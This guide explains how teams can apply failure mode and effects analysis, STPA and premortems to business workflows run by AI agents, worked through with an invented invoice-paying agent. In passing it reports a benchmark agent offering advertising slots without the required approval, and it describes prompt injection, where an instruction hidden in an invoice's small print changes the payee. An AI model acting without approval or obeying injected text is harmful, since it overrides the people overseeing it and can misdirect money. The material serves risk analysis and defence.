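# Failure mode and effects analysis for business workflows run by AI agents

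## Agent workflows and three methods of finding failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system can fail before anyone depends on it. For each step in the system, a team records in a table how the step can go wrong, why, what would follow, and how anybody would notice. Engineers have applied FMEA to weapons, spacecraft and cars since the mid-twentieth century. A team can also apply it to an office task that a company hands to an AI agent, such as paying invoices or answering customers. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems.

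Suppose a finance team has written a task specification for an agent but has not yet put the agent into use. The specification describes what the agent is to do, with what tools and permissions, and when it must stop or ask. The team should run the agent a few times and watch, but a handful of good runs is weaker evidence about an agent than about ordinary software. The team can also look for possible failures with three methods that need only a description of the plan: FMEA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the premortem. STPA is a search for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between the parts of a system. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

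### What belongs to an agent workflow

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes that software: code that turns the model's text into actions, code that feeds the results back, connections to outside tools, and some form of memory. For a business task, the analysis should cover the whole agent workflow, which is the arrangement in which the agent does the task, including its tools, data, permissions and the people who check it. For invoices, the workflow includes the mailbox, the supplier records, the payment system and the manager who approves large sums. It also includes the decision whether the agent may release money or only prepare a payment for someone else to release.

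The wide boundary matters because one symptom can have causes in different places. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a tool call that keeps failing. The agent may be ignoring the error message and trying again, in which case the remedy is to limit retries. Or the agent's request may be fine but the outside service has changed its interface, and then rewriting the agent's instructions won't help. The study covers 1,196 failures from public software projects on GitHub, and the largest group occurred where agents carry out steps through tools. Developers report the failures they can see, so the true mix may differ. Still, a team that reviews only the wording of the task would miss many failures.

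An automated process can use a language model without being an agent. Reid and colleagues exclude fixed pipelines, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps and the model carries out some of them. A pipeline that reads an invoice number, looks up the purchase order and shows both to a clerk will always follow that sequence. An agent with the same tools might write to the supplier first, or decide that it doesn't need the purchase order.

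### Why a few good runs prove little

Software testers normally expect the same input to give the same output, but an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The main reason is that a language model generates its text partly at random. Turning the randomness down does not eliminate the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever a model allowed it, and success still varied from run to run. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on a provider's servers are enough to change a model's output. The agents mostly took the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, requires deterministic execution for flight-critical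 software.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents into simulated organisations for a working day. In one task, the agent fills in for a TV programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show and an advertiser's slot. The agent has to fix the schedule, and it must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, got everything right in one of its three runs. In the other two it offered the airtime without approval, and in one of those it tried to retract the offer after the email had gone. A team that had seen only the successful run could have deployed the agent without knowing about this failure. Across the benchmark, Astra 6.2 solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs and 50.0% in all three.

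Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 simulated business workflows 20 times, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of individual runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the workflows, and in only about 36% of runs on the rest. If every workflow had the same 66.5% chance of success, almost none would have succeeded 20 times in a row, so the model's reliability must vary widely between workflows. Many failed runs also ended without errors, after the agent had made technically valid changes to records, so an error-free log is poor evidence that the work was done correctly.

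On some tasks, an agent's results hardly vary from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks, including six that it never fully completed.

Wording accounts for part of the difference between tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, all now old, ten times each on 19 small tasks with simulated tools. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, made the values that agents passed to their tools 28% less consistent than clear requests did. Wording affected this consistency more than the choice of model did. Variation in those values did little harm in itself. Runs went wrong more often where agents varied in which tools they called, and vague wording increased that variation too. Only four of the tasks were vague,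 so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the team writing a task controls its wording.

How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a reviewer is there to catch mistakes; in an unattended workflow, the agent's mistakes become the company's own. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

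People who build agent workflows do not seem to plan much for the model being wrong. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers 6,003 workflows from n8n, a platform for linking business applications. Fewer than a third (1,829) had any platform-level error handling, and the researchers could tie it to the language model's output in only 684. People may also be checking results outside the workflow file, where the researchers could not see it.

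### FMEA: upwards from one step

FMEA first appeared in a US military procedure in 1949, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that Ford and Toyota were both using the method before 1977, the year some histories say Ford invented it. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave Apollo engineers guidelines for finding the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The criticality analysis ranks the failures.

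The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) explains the reasoning in detail. The analyst lists the ways an item could fail, called failure modes, and traces the effects of each on the item itself, the next level up, and the whole system. The analyst then rates the worst consequence, records how an operator would notice the failure, and proposes a remedy. A short checklist helps the analyst find less obvious failures: acting too early, not acting when due, acting only intermittently, failing to stop, losing the output, or producing a degraded one. The checklist applies to agents almost unchanged. For example, an invoice agent can act too early by paying before approval, or fail to stop by continuing to pay after the supplier has cancelled the order.

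The standard explicitly excludes software, so an FMEA of an agent has to adapt the method. The adaptation is fairly natural because the standard lets an analyst list functions instead of physical parts, and the steps of a workflow are functions. The analysis produces a table with one row for each failure mode, usually with scores that rank the rows by urgency. CSIRO rates the method as relatively easy to use but warns that the team's expertise limits the quality of the result.

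### STPA: downwards from the losses

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for systems in which this piece-by-piece approach misses too much. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes a series of accidents in which nothing broke. In Washington state, a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every part had worked as its designers intended, so a table of broken parts would not have included this accident.

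An STPA analyst starts from the losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the workflow wants to avoid, such as money paid to the wrong party. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under bad but possible conditions, and finally examines the instructions that pass between people, software and agent. An unsafe control action is an instruction or action that creates a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. For example, a clerk might update a supplier's bank details whenever a plausible email asks for it, while the agent promptly pays whatever account is on file. A fraudster could then send such an email and receive the supplier's payment, even though the clerk and the agent both followed their instructions.

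STPA produces a list of such actions, the circumstances that would cause them, and the constraints that the design must enforce. The analysis can begin while the system is still a concept. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found everything older methods found and more, with less effort, though this is the developers' own account of their method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies both FMEA and STPA to AI. It runs FMEA forward from single components and recommends STPA for systems that mix people and technology. In its STPA example, an automated filter lets a disguised dangerous request through, and the human override comes too late.

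### The premortem: backwards from an imagined failure

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, described the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* after using it for some time. McDermott (2023), who once worked for him, remembers him turning a project kickoff into a premortem about twenty years earlier.

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a method in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, and the team reads them out one at a time until the list is complete. Asking people to explain a failure that has supposedly happened, instead of what might go wrong as in a usual review meeting, makes it safer to voice doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal. Klein also drew on earlier experiments with imagined hindsight.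 In one of his sessions, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The result is an unordered list of reasons for failure, which may not cover every step. But the team can produce it without a diagram, scores or training in safety engineering.

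### Why red teaming usually comes late

Red teaming is testing a built system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. To test an agent that processes invoices, a tester might put an instruction to change the payee in an invoice's small print. This is an attempt at prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in an email, document or web page as an instruction. Reid and colleagues place red teaming among several tools for staged testing, in which a company starts with simulations and only gradually moves the system toward use with real consequences.

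Red teamers need a system to attack, and by the time one exists, the project team has usually settled the permissions, connected the tools and promised a launch date. A finding that calls for a different design is unwelcome at that point. CSIRO describes the same pattern with ethical problems in AI, which projects often discover in late testing, which causes delays. Paper analysis can have the same problem. In 1980, the Department of Defense complained that analysts did FMECA too late and too far from the designers, so it improved few designs.

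The problem is somewhat smaller with agents, because a team can often build a rough version quickly and attack it. But a rough version with a test mailbox lacks the real permissions, suppliers and approvers, and many failures can involve these. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue for methods that find risks before a system is in use and that smaller projects can apply without much mathematics. They include FMECA, which they consider still uncommon in AI.

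### One failure at a time

Before starting an FMEA, a team should know that the method assumes only one thing fails at a time. Under the Department of Defense procedure, an analyst who traces the effects of a failure treats it as "the only failure in the system". This is sensible for hardware, because two sound parts seldom break at the same moment and analyzing combinations of failures would be unmanageable. A process with 20 steps and five failure modes per step needs 100 rows to cover single failures, but nearly 5,000 to cover every pair.

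The assumption that everything else works when one part fails suits agents badly, partly because errors pass from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000. An analyst can trace the effects of one misreading in an FMEA, but an analyst who assumes that everything else works will expect the purchasing agent to question a tenfold jump, even though agents typically accept what another agent gives them.

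Failures also come in groups. Agents built on similar models can go wrong on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. A company that has a second, similar model check the first one's payments may believe it has two independent safeguards, even though both could misread the same smudged invoice. A vague line in the task specification can also cause errors at every step that relies on it. More generally, Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing a system's parts separately works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together.

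The 1980 procedure normally considers failures one at a time, but when a failure can't be detected, the analyst must also ask what a second failure on top of it would do. Such failures are a special case in hardware but may be common with agents, given how many failed runs ended cleanly in the 20-run tests by Li and colleagues. A team that uses FMEA on an agent should therefore suppose, for each serious failure in the table, that the check meant to catch it has failed too. STPA and the premortem don't assume that failures happen one at a time, since an STPA analyst looks at interactions directly and people in a premortem can imagine several things going wrong at once.

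| Method | Input | Output | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A briefing on the plan | A list of reasons for the imagined failure | Everyone working on the plan | Part of one meeting |
| FMEA | The steps of the workflow | A table of failure modes with causes, effects and ways of noticing | People who know each step well | Grows with the number of steps; the team reopens it when the design changes |
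| STPA | The losses to avoid, and a diagram of who or what instructs whom | Unsafe control actions, how they could arise, and constraints on the design | People who know how the parts interact, and someone who has learned the method | Can start from a concept; grows as the design gains detail |
| Red teaming | A working version of the system | A record of the ways in which testers made it misbehave | Testers with access to the system, preferably not its builders | Starts once there is something to attack; testers repeat it after changes |

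## Describing the agent's task and holding a premortem on it

Before using any of the three methods, a team should check that its description of the plan is good enough to analyse. Often the only document is the prompt, a page or two of instructions telling the agent what it should do. An analyst also needs to know what the agent could do with its tools and what the people around it will be doing.

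SKMurphy's *how to tell when your team has a workable plan of action* (2012) reproduces a checklist for plans from Klein's book *Sources of Power*. A plan should include its purpose, its intended outcome, the sequence of steps, the reasons for them, the main decisions that may come up, and the outcomes to avoid. The reasons are easy to leave out, but they help an analyst see when a step has failed. For example, a company matches invoices to purchase orders so that it doesn't pay for goods nobody ordered. An analyst who knows this will notice that an agent hasn't done the job if it compares the order numbers and ignores the quantities.

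Klein wrote the list for people. For an agent, the team should add the following to every step:

- the tool that the agent uses, and everything that the permission behind it allows
- the data that the agent reads, and who else can write to that data
- the records that it changes and the messages that it sends
- whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long
- who approves the action, and whether this happens before or after it takes effect
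- when the agent must stop or ask

Permissions need the most care, because business software often grants more access than a task requires. A team that wants an agent to change one field in a supplier's record may have to let it edit the whole record, for every supplier. The specification should then list the wider permission. It should also mark each limit on the agent as an instruction or an enforced rule. An instruction is part of the prompt, and the agent may misread or ignore it. Software outside the agent applies an enforced rule, so the agent can't override it.

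The checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* sorts an agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent makes alone. It also calls for acceptance criteria, the results an agent must achieve before launch, and for a log of the agent's actions in each run. If nobody reviews a decision, the team should list the reviewer as "nobody" so that a reader can ask whether that was intentional.

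A stop condition should depend on something a tester can check. For example, a tester can use a single false invoice to check "Stop if the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file", whereas "Stop if anything looks suspicious" leaves the agent to decide what is suspicious. Clear wording also helps the agent, because vague requests made agents less consistent in Yagubyan's tests.

### An agent that pays invoices

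Consider an invented company that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, or about 100 each working day. Its finance team wants an agent to handle them in six steps. About nine invoices in ten are for less than 5,000 euros, and the agent can pay these without approval. The team's draft looks like this:

| Step | Reads | Changes or sends | What the permission allows | Undoing it | Approval and stopping |
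|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Emails and attachments in the invoice mailbox | A draft invoice in the accounting system | Reading everything in the mailbox | Easy until payment | No approval; stops if the file won't open |
| 2. Match it to an order | Purchase orders and delivery records | A link between invoice and order | Linking any invoice to any open order | Easy until payment | No approval; passes the invoice to a clerk if no order matches |
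| 3. Code the cost | The list of cost codes; past invoices | The cost code and department | Using any code | Possible until the month's accounts close | Nobody; no stop condition |
| 4. Update supplier bank details on request | The email with the request; the supplier's record | The account number in the record | Editing every field of every supplier's record | Easy for the record, but not for money already sent | Nobody; no stop condition |
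| 5. Schedule payment | The draft invoice; the supplier's record | An entry in the daily payment run | Any number of payments to any supplier on file | Possible until the run leaves at 4 p.m. | Finance manager approves payments of 5,000 euros or more; nobody below that |
| 6. Notify the supplier | The payment entry; the supplier's address | An email | Sending any text or attachment to any address | Impossible | Nobody; no stop condition |

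Some weaknesses are visible before any formal analysis. The 5,000-euro threshold is the only enforced rule, and the payment system applies it to each payment separately, so nothing limits the total the agent can pay in a day. The words "on request" in step 4 don't specify whose request, so anyone who can write to the mailbox can ask for a change. About 1,800 payments a month will go out without human approval, to whatever accounts are on file at the time.

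The team should draw up this table with the clerk who currently pays the invoices. A written procedure may leave out steps an experienced clerk takes out of habit, such as phoning a supplier whose invoice looks odd.

### Who should attend, and when

The most detailed practical guide is *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run US Department of Energy sites. It draws on 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommends inviting people from each function in the project, plus a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the team who is likely to question the team's habits. For the invoice agent, the group could consist of the clerk, a buyer who knows the suppliers, the accountant who closes the books, the finance manager who approves large payments, and the person who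 set up the agent's permissions. The wild card might be someone from another department that has automated its own paperwork.

Premortem attendees don't need a technical background. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes a cybersecurity premortem by Faily, Parkin and Lyle in which people from outside IT contributed readily.

Advice differs on who should run the session. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, rule out the chief executive and the project's champion, and prefer a respected person with no stake in the outcome. In a case from McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a technology company's project leader ran the session himself and gave the first reason for the imagined failure, to show that he wanted honesty. A team can get the benefits of both approaches if an outsider runs the session and the project leader gives the first reason.

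EFCOG recommends holding the premortem early, because people feel less guilty about naming risks before anyone has put much work into the plan. For an agent, a good time is after the team writes the specification and before it first demonstrates the agent to management. Open University Business School's *The pre-mortem mindset* warns that teams can treat early progress as proof that their assumptions are right, and a smooth demonstration of an agent could easily have this effect.

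### Running the session

Klein's procedure starts with a briefing in which the project leader goes through the table step by step, covering the first weeks of operation as well as the launch. The leader should also say that the group will look for remedies later in the meeting. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), a report on a pilot workshop about AI for disease surveillance, found that groups discussed misuse more candidly when they knew a stage for fixing the problems would follow.

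Whoever runs the session then states as fact that the agent has failed, and gives a date. For the invoice agent, they might say that it is next June, the agent has been paying invoices since January, and yesterday the company switched it off for good. EFCOG's version describes a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. The announcement should leave out the cause. McDermott tells people that a crystal ball has shown the failure but isn't good enough to show the reasons.

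Next, everyone writes alone and in silence. McDermott allows two minutes, while EFCOG allows up to 20 and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing. The silence matters because groups that brainstorm aloud produce fewer different ideas than people who work alone, according to earlier research cited in Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem*. It also gives quiet people a chance to contribute. At a class that McDermott attended, Klein handed out an agenda with oddities in it and asked for comments, but nobody offered any. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up.

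For the invoice agent, the sheets of paper might include these answers:

- Clerk: "We paid a fraudster for five weeks. Someone emailed new bank details in a supplier's name, and the agent saved them."
- Buyer: "One supplier split every 9,800-euro invoice in two, so no manager ever saw them."
- Accountant: "Rent for the new warehouse went under office supplies from January to May."
- Finance manager: "I had ten payments a day to approve. By the third week I had stopped opening the invoices."
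- Person who set up the permissions: "The payment system timed out, the agent tried again, and both payments went through."
- Wild card: "Suppliers wrote back to complain about wrong amounts, and nobody was reading the replies."

Several of these concern people. The finance manager's would be hard to find by testing the agent and is embarrassing to admit in an ordinary meeting.

Group members then take turns sharing their answers, one new reason at a time. EFCOG explains that if the first speaker read out a whole list, the others might have nothing left to contribute. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues asked for a show of hands after each reason to see who else had written it. The count doesn't measure how likely a failure is, because a reason with one hand up may come from the only person who knows that part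 of the work.

In Klein's version, the project manager revises the plan after the meeting. In later versions, the participants start working on remedies during the meeting. In EFCOG's version, the whole group writes a remedy under each risk, and then each person puts about three stickers on the risks that worry them most. In McDermott's version, people spend another two minutes writing what they themselves can do to make the failure less likely. The invoice team could note its proposed remedies but leave the draft unchanged until it has finished the FMEA and STPA, so that it applies all three methods to the same design.

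A workflow with several stages may need more than one premortem. Bettin and five colleagues were designing a scheme for libraries to lend tablets connected to human tutors. In an hour and a half, they held one premortem on the tutoring session and another on borrowing and returning the tablet. They listed 30 failures and 33 remedies, with 15 of the remedies new to everyone in the group. In the second premortem, they raised the risks that librarians would make the device sound difficult and that borrowers would hide damage. The invoice team could hold one premortem on steps 1 to 3, where the agent only prepares records, and another on steps 4 to 6, where money and messages leave the company.

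### What the experiments measured

The best-known number about premortems comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain an event that had certainly happened or one that might happen, and people explaining the certain event gave about 30% more reasons. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Yet Klein wrote in 2007 that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%. EFCOG, which attached his article to its guide, restated this as an improvement of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The experiment supports presenting the failure as certain, but a longer list may just contain more weak reasons.

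Gallop and Bischoff did look at quality, in an experiment they published with a colleague in 2016 and which Collins describes. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Every team received the same plan to add a fuse that would set off a torpedo near its target instead of only on contact. They had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. Some teams had learned the premortem, and others had learned brainstorming. According to Dickinson, there were 51 people in the premortem teams and 50 in the brainstorming teams. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it, and counted a risk as good if it scored above 70 on both.

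The premortem teams found more good-quality risks and proposed better changes. They were also better at identifying severe problems that the planners of the real torpedo project had missed. This experiment is the most relevant one for a team that wants to find failures, because the panel could compare the answers with what had happened in the real project. But 101 people in groups of that size make only about 20 teams, a small sample for comparing two methods. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

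*Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) reports an experiment closer to the invoice example, on how audit teams think of possible frauds. According to Dickinson's summary, the 111 participants came from one of the four largest accounting firms, and those who used a premortem produced more and better ideas than those who brainstormed.

Other studies measured how confident people felt about a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 students a university's plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students held a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, critiqued the plan freely, or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the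 premortem group. Keysor and colleagues found a similar result with 53 students and a plan for dealing with a security breach. Imagining failure lowered confidence compared with a control group, but imagining success did not change it significantly. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group.

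Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people had thought. A finance manager who feels less sure about the invoice agent after a premortem may check it more carefully, but these experiments didn't test whether anyone found the plan's real faults.

*Premortem light* (2016) tested a short version of the premortem on 48 student cadets at Michigan Tech, who planned and carried out six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used the premortem on half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans on the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, and took no longer overall. A fuller account from 2017 reports 52 cadets and adds two comparisons with an exercise in which people describe the worst case. In one, 72 people worked alone, and the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than the worst-case exercise.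 In the other, with 82 participants, it produced more reasons. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any exercise that makes people think hard about failure.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) is the largest set of studies and the most critical of the method. It reports three experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that they had done badly and listed the reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without knowing whether it would be good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it blamed more of their failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no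 more likely to do anything to improve their results.

The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, mostly in an online study. In a team, the accountant can point out something the buyer could have prevented, and the buyer may do the same for the accountant. The finding is still a good reason to check what happens after a premortem, because a team can list many problems, leave the meeting sobered, and then launch the agent unchanged.

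### A premortem on two fictional law firms

Engelland (2026) applies the idea to agents in *Premortem*, published by the Thomson Reuters Institute. He imagines that it is 2028 and two law firms have given up on their agent projects. Both firms are invented, but he says the ways they fail are real.

The first firm has 400 lawyers and has recently introduced a chatbot without trouble. Its agents do well on made-up data in a test environment, but the firm's real files include 13 years of improvised folders, and contracts are scattered through senior partners' email. The project breaks down at the conflicts check, in which a firm makes sure a new client's interests don't clash with those of an existing one. The firm's documents list four steps for this. In practice there are seven, plus a phone call to Linda in accounting, who has been there for 19 years and remembers which clients have a difficult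 history. Without that call, the agent finds no conflict on file and sends a new client to the one group of lawyers that had informally agreed never to act for it. The firm has human reviewers, but they have been approving work they can't follow.

The second firm is larger and more careful. It limits its agents to low-risk work such as reminding lawyers of deadlines. The reminders work, but the lawyers ignore them because they trust their own spreadsheets and calendars. No bonuses depend on the project, but someone would be blamed for a missed deadline. After 18 months, the project has run out of money.

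A story like this can show how a failure might develop across several people and systems. The second firm's failure would be easy to miss in a table of the agent's steps, since every step works. The story also suggests questions a team can answer about its own workflow. The invoice team could ask the clerk which suppliers she would never pay without a phone call, and then check whether the draft includes that information. It could also ask the finance manager what he will look at when he approves ten payments a day.

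The story can't show how often any of this happens, or that better documentation would have saved the first firm. Engelland chose the causes and the outcomes together, so they are bound to fit. Writing alone, he also can't reproduce the part of a premortem in which the clerk knows something the project leader doesn't. Records of real incidents are better evidence of how agents fail, and they give his first story some support. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of incident reports from one working agent system and traced the longest-lasting failures to the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly.

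### How a premortem goes wrong

Many first answers are too vague to use. McDermott tells people to go beyond "budget, time, or management". With agents, the equivalent vague answer is "the AI made a mistake". Whoever runs the session should ask which step went wrong, what the agent did, and why nobody noticed.

Other answers attribute the failure to causes outside the team, as participants in the study by Gandhi and colleagues tended to do. These causes may be real, since fraudsters do write to finance departments and model providers do change their models. But the team decided what the agent may do when a fraudster writes, and it can change that decision. For each outside cause, the group should therefore name the part of its own design that let the cause do harm.

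| First answer | After asking how it happened | What the team can decide | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI made mistakes" | The agent matched an invoice by order number alone and paid for 100 boxes when 10 had arrived | What counts as a match in step 2 | Buyer |
| "Fraud" | An email in a supplier's name gave a new account number, and the agent saved it | Whether the agent may change bank details at all, and on what proof | Finance manager |
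| "The provider changed the model" | After an update, the agent began to read 1.250 euros as one euro and 25 cents | Who tests the agent again after an update | Person who set up the agent |

The last column gives each finding an owner and a date, because a finding that belongs to everyone is easy to forget. This at least means that someone has to decide what to do about it. Even teams that think of remedies may not adopt them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who were spending a year on developing video games. Their premortems produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching plots, but few teams made their games simpler. The invoice team could also be tempted to leave step 4 as it is, because the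 obvious remedy there is to take a feature away from the agent.

A premortem can also cause trouble in an organisation. Atlantic Council (2017), on government strategy, warns that the results may leak and that opponents of a plan may use the exercise to weaken or delay it. The Council held its own premortems quietly and kept no written record. A team preparing an agent needs a record to use the findings in the rest of the analysis, but it can leave out who said what. Koller and Lovallo address the fear of delay by holding the premortem after the decision to go ahead, so that people discuss remedies rather than whether to cancel. That may make people more willing to talk, but it would be a poor arrangement for an agent that can pay out money, unless the company decides separately whether to launch it.

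Even a well-run premortem misses risks. EFCOG's 39 premortems took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, with 11 to 60 per session. Project teams later went through their work one activity at a time, often with lists of typical risks to prompt them. Of the 425 risks in the project registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and 26% from the later reviews. The premortems came first, so teams had their first chance to list the obvious risks then, and nobody knows how many risks both methods missed. But the risks added later were about as serious as the earlier ones. EFCOG suggests this is because the teams knew more about their projects by then, or because going through the activities one by one made them more thorough. Bettin and colleagues likewise call the premortem "a complement but not a substitute" for more deliberate methods where the hazards are high.

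## Filling in the failure table step by step

The invoice team starts its FMEA with the six steps in its specification. It writes one row for each way a step can go wrong, and copies in the premortem answers that fit a step.

### Working across a row

The first column holds the step, and the second holds its function, which is the reason for the step and an item on Klein's checklist. The function of step 2 is to make sure the company pays only for goods it ordered and received.

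The next step is to fill in the failure mode and its cause. A failure mode with several causes needs several rows if the remedies differ, as with the failing tool call that Li and colleagues describe in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. The cause column should therefore show whether the failure starts in the agent, its surroundings or both. Li and colleagues also examined 50 failures during tool use and could see how developers had fixed 17 of them. Ten of the 17 began in the agent's surroundings, and developers made all ten fixes outside the agent. The other seven began in the agent, but developers changed the agent itself in only four.

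The next two columns describe how the error affects the next step and what loss it causes the business. In its FMEA guide for project managers, CSIRO recommends including ethical failures as well as technical ones, so the business column should also cover harm to people outside the company. For example, an agent that pays the biggest suppliers first might never cause the finance team any trouble, while small suppliers wait for money they urgently need.

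The existing control is whatever is already meant to stop the failure from causing a loss. It helps to leave this column empty at first. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) did so in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, in their FMEA of a hospital workflow where a model marks possible tumours on a scan and a physician decides on the treatment. They followed a radiotherapy procedure in which analysts ignore existing safeguards on the first pass so that these don't bias the analysis. When the invoice team later fills in the column, it can copy from the specification whether each control is an instruction or an enforced rule.

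A good answer to the question of how anybody would notice a failure names a person, what they would see, and when. "It will be in the log" is seldom good enough, since failed runs often end without errors. Even when people know that a run failed, they may not be able to tell why from the log. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models the full records of failed runs and a list of possible failure types. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both now old, picked the right type about one time in five. The researchers' own tool, which organises the record into a graph and checks it for one type of failure at a time, reached 46% at best. Newer models may do better, but a team should test them before relying on them for this.

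The owner, in the last column, is the person who can change that part of the workflow. For a wrong cost code, the owner is the accountant, who maintains the list of codes.

### Wording a failure mode

A usable failure mode describes the agent's error in terms of records, messages or money that somebody could check. "Pays an invoice already paid" is usable because a clerk can search for two payments with the same invoice number, and a tester can submit one invoice twice and see whether the agent pays it both times.

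"Hallucination", the common word for a model making something up, is too vague for the failure table. It might mean an invented order number at step 2 and an invented payment date at step 6, which have different effects, controls and owners. Using the word also means guessing at the cause. "Prompt injection" is vague too, since it describes how an attacker gets in but not what the agent then does. The hospital table's entry "faulty model prediction" covers both missing a tumour and reporting one that isn't there. The first error could leave a patient untreated, and the second could lead to needless treatment.

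A failure mode can also be too narrow. The team doesn't need separate rows for paying a Dutch supplier twice and paying a Danish supplier twice. If two versions of a failure have the same cause, effects, control and owner, one row is enough.

### Lists of failures that others have seen

People filling in a table tend to think of failures they have seen before, and they soon run out of ideas. The military checklist from 1980 helps identify timing failures and missing output, but it predates language models. Several research groups have since collected agent failures and sorted them into types. A team can go through one of these lists at each step and ask what each type of failure would look like there.

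*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the list that later researchers usually compare theirs with. Six experts developed it from 150 records of agents working together on coding, mathematics and general tasks. To test the definitions, three people independently labelled the same runs. Their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77.

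MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
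- **Checking the work:** stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking wrongly.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), on human judgment in autonomous systems, links these groups to three places where a company can put a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the work finished. The invoice team has only one agent, but that agent still hands off invoices to a clerk and payments to a manager.

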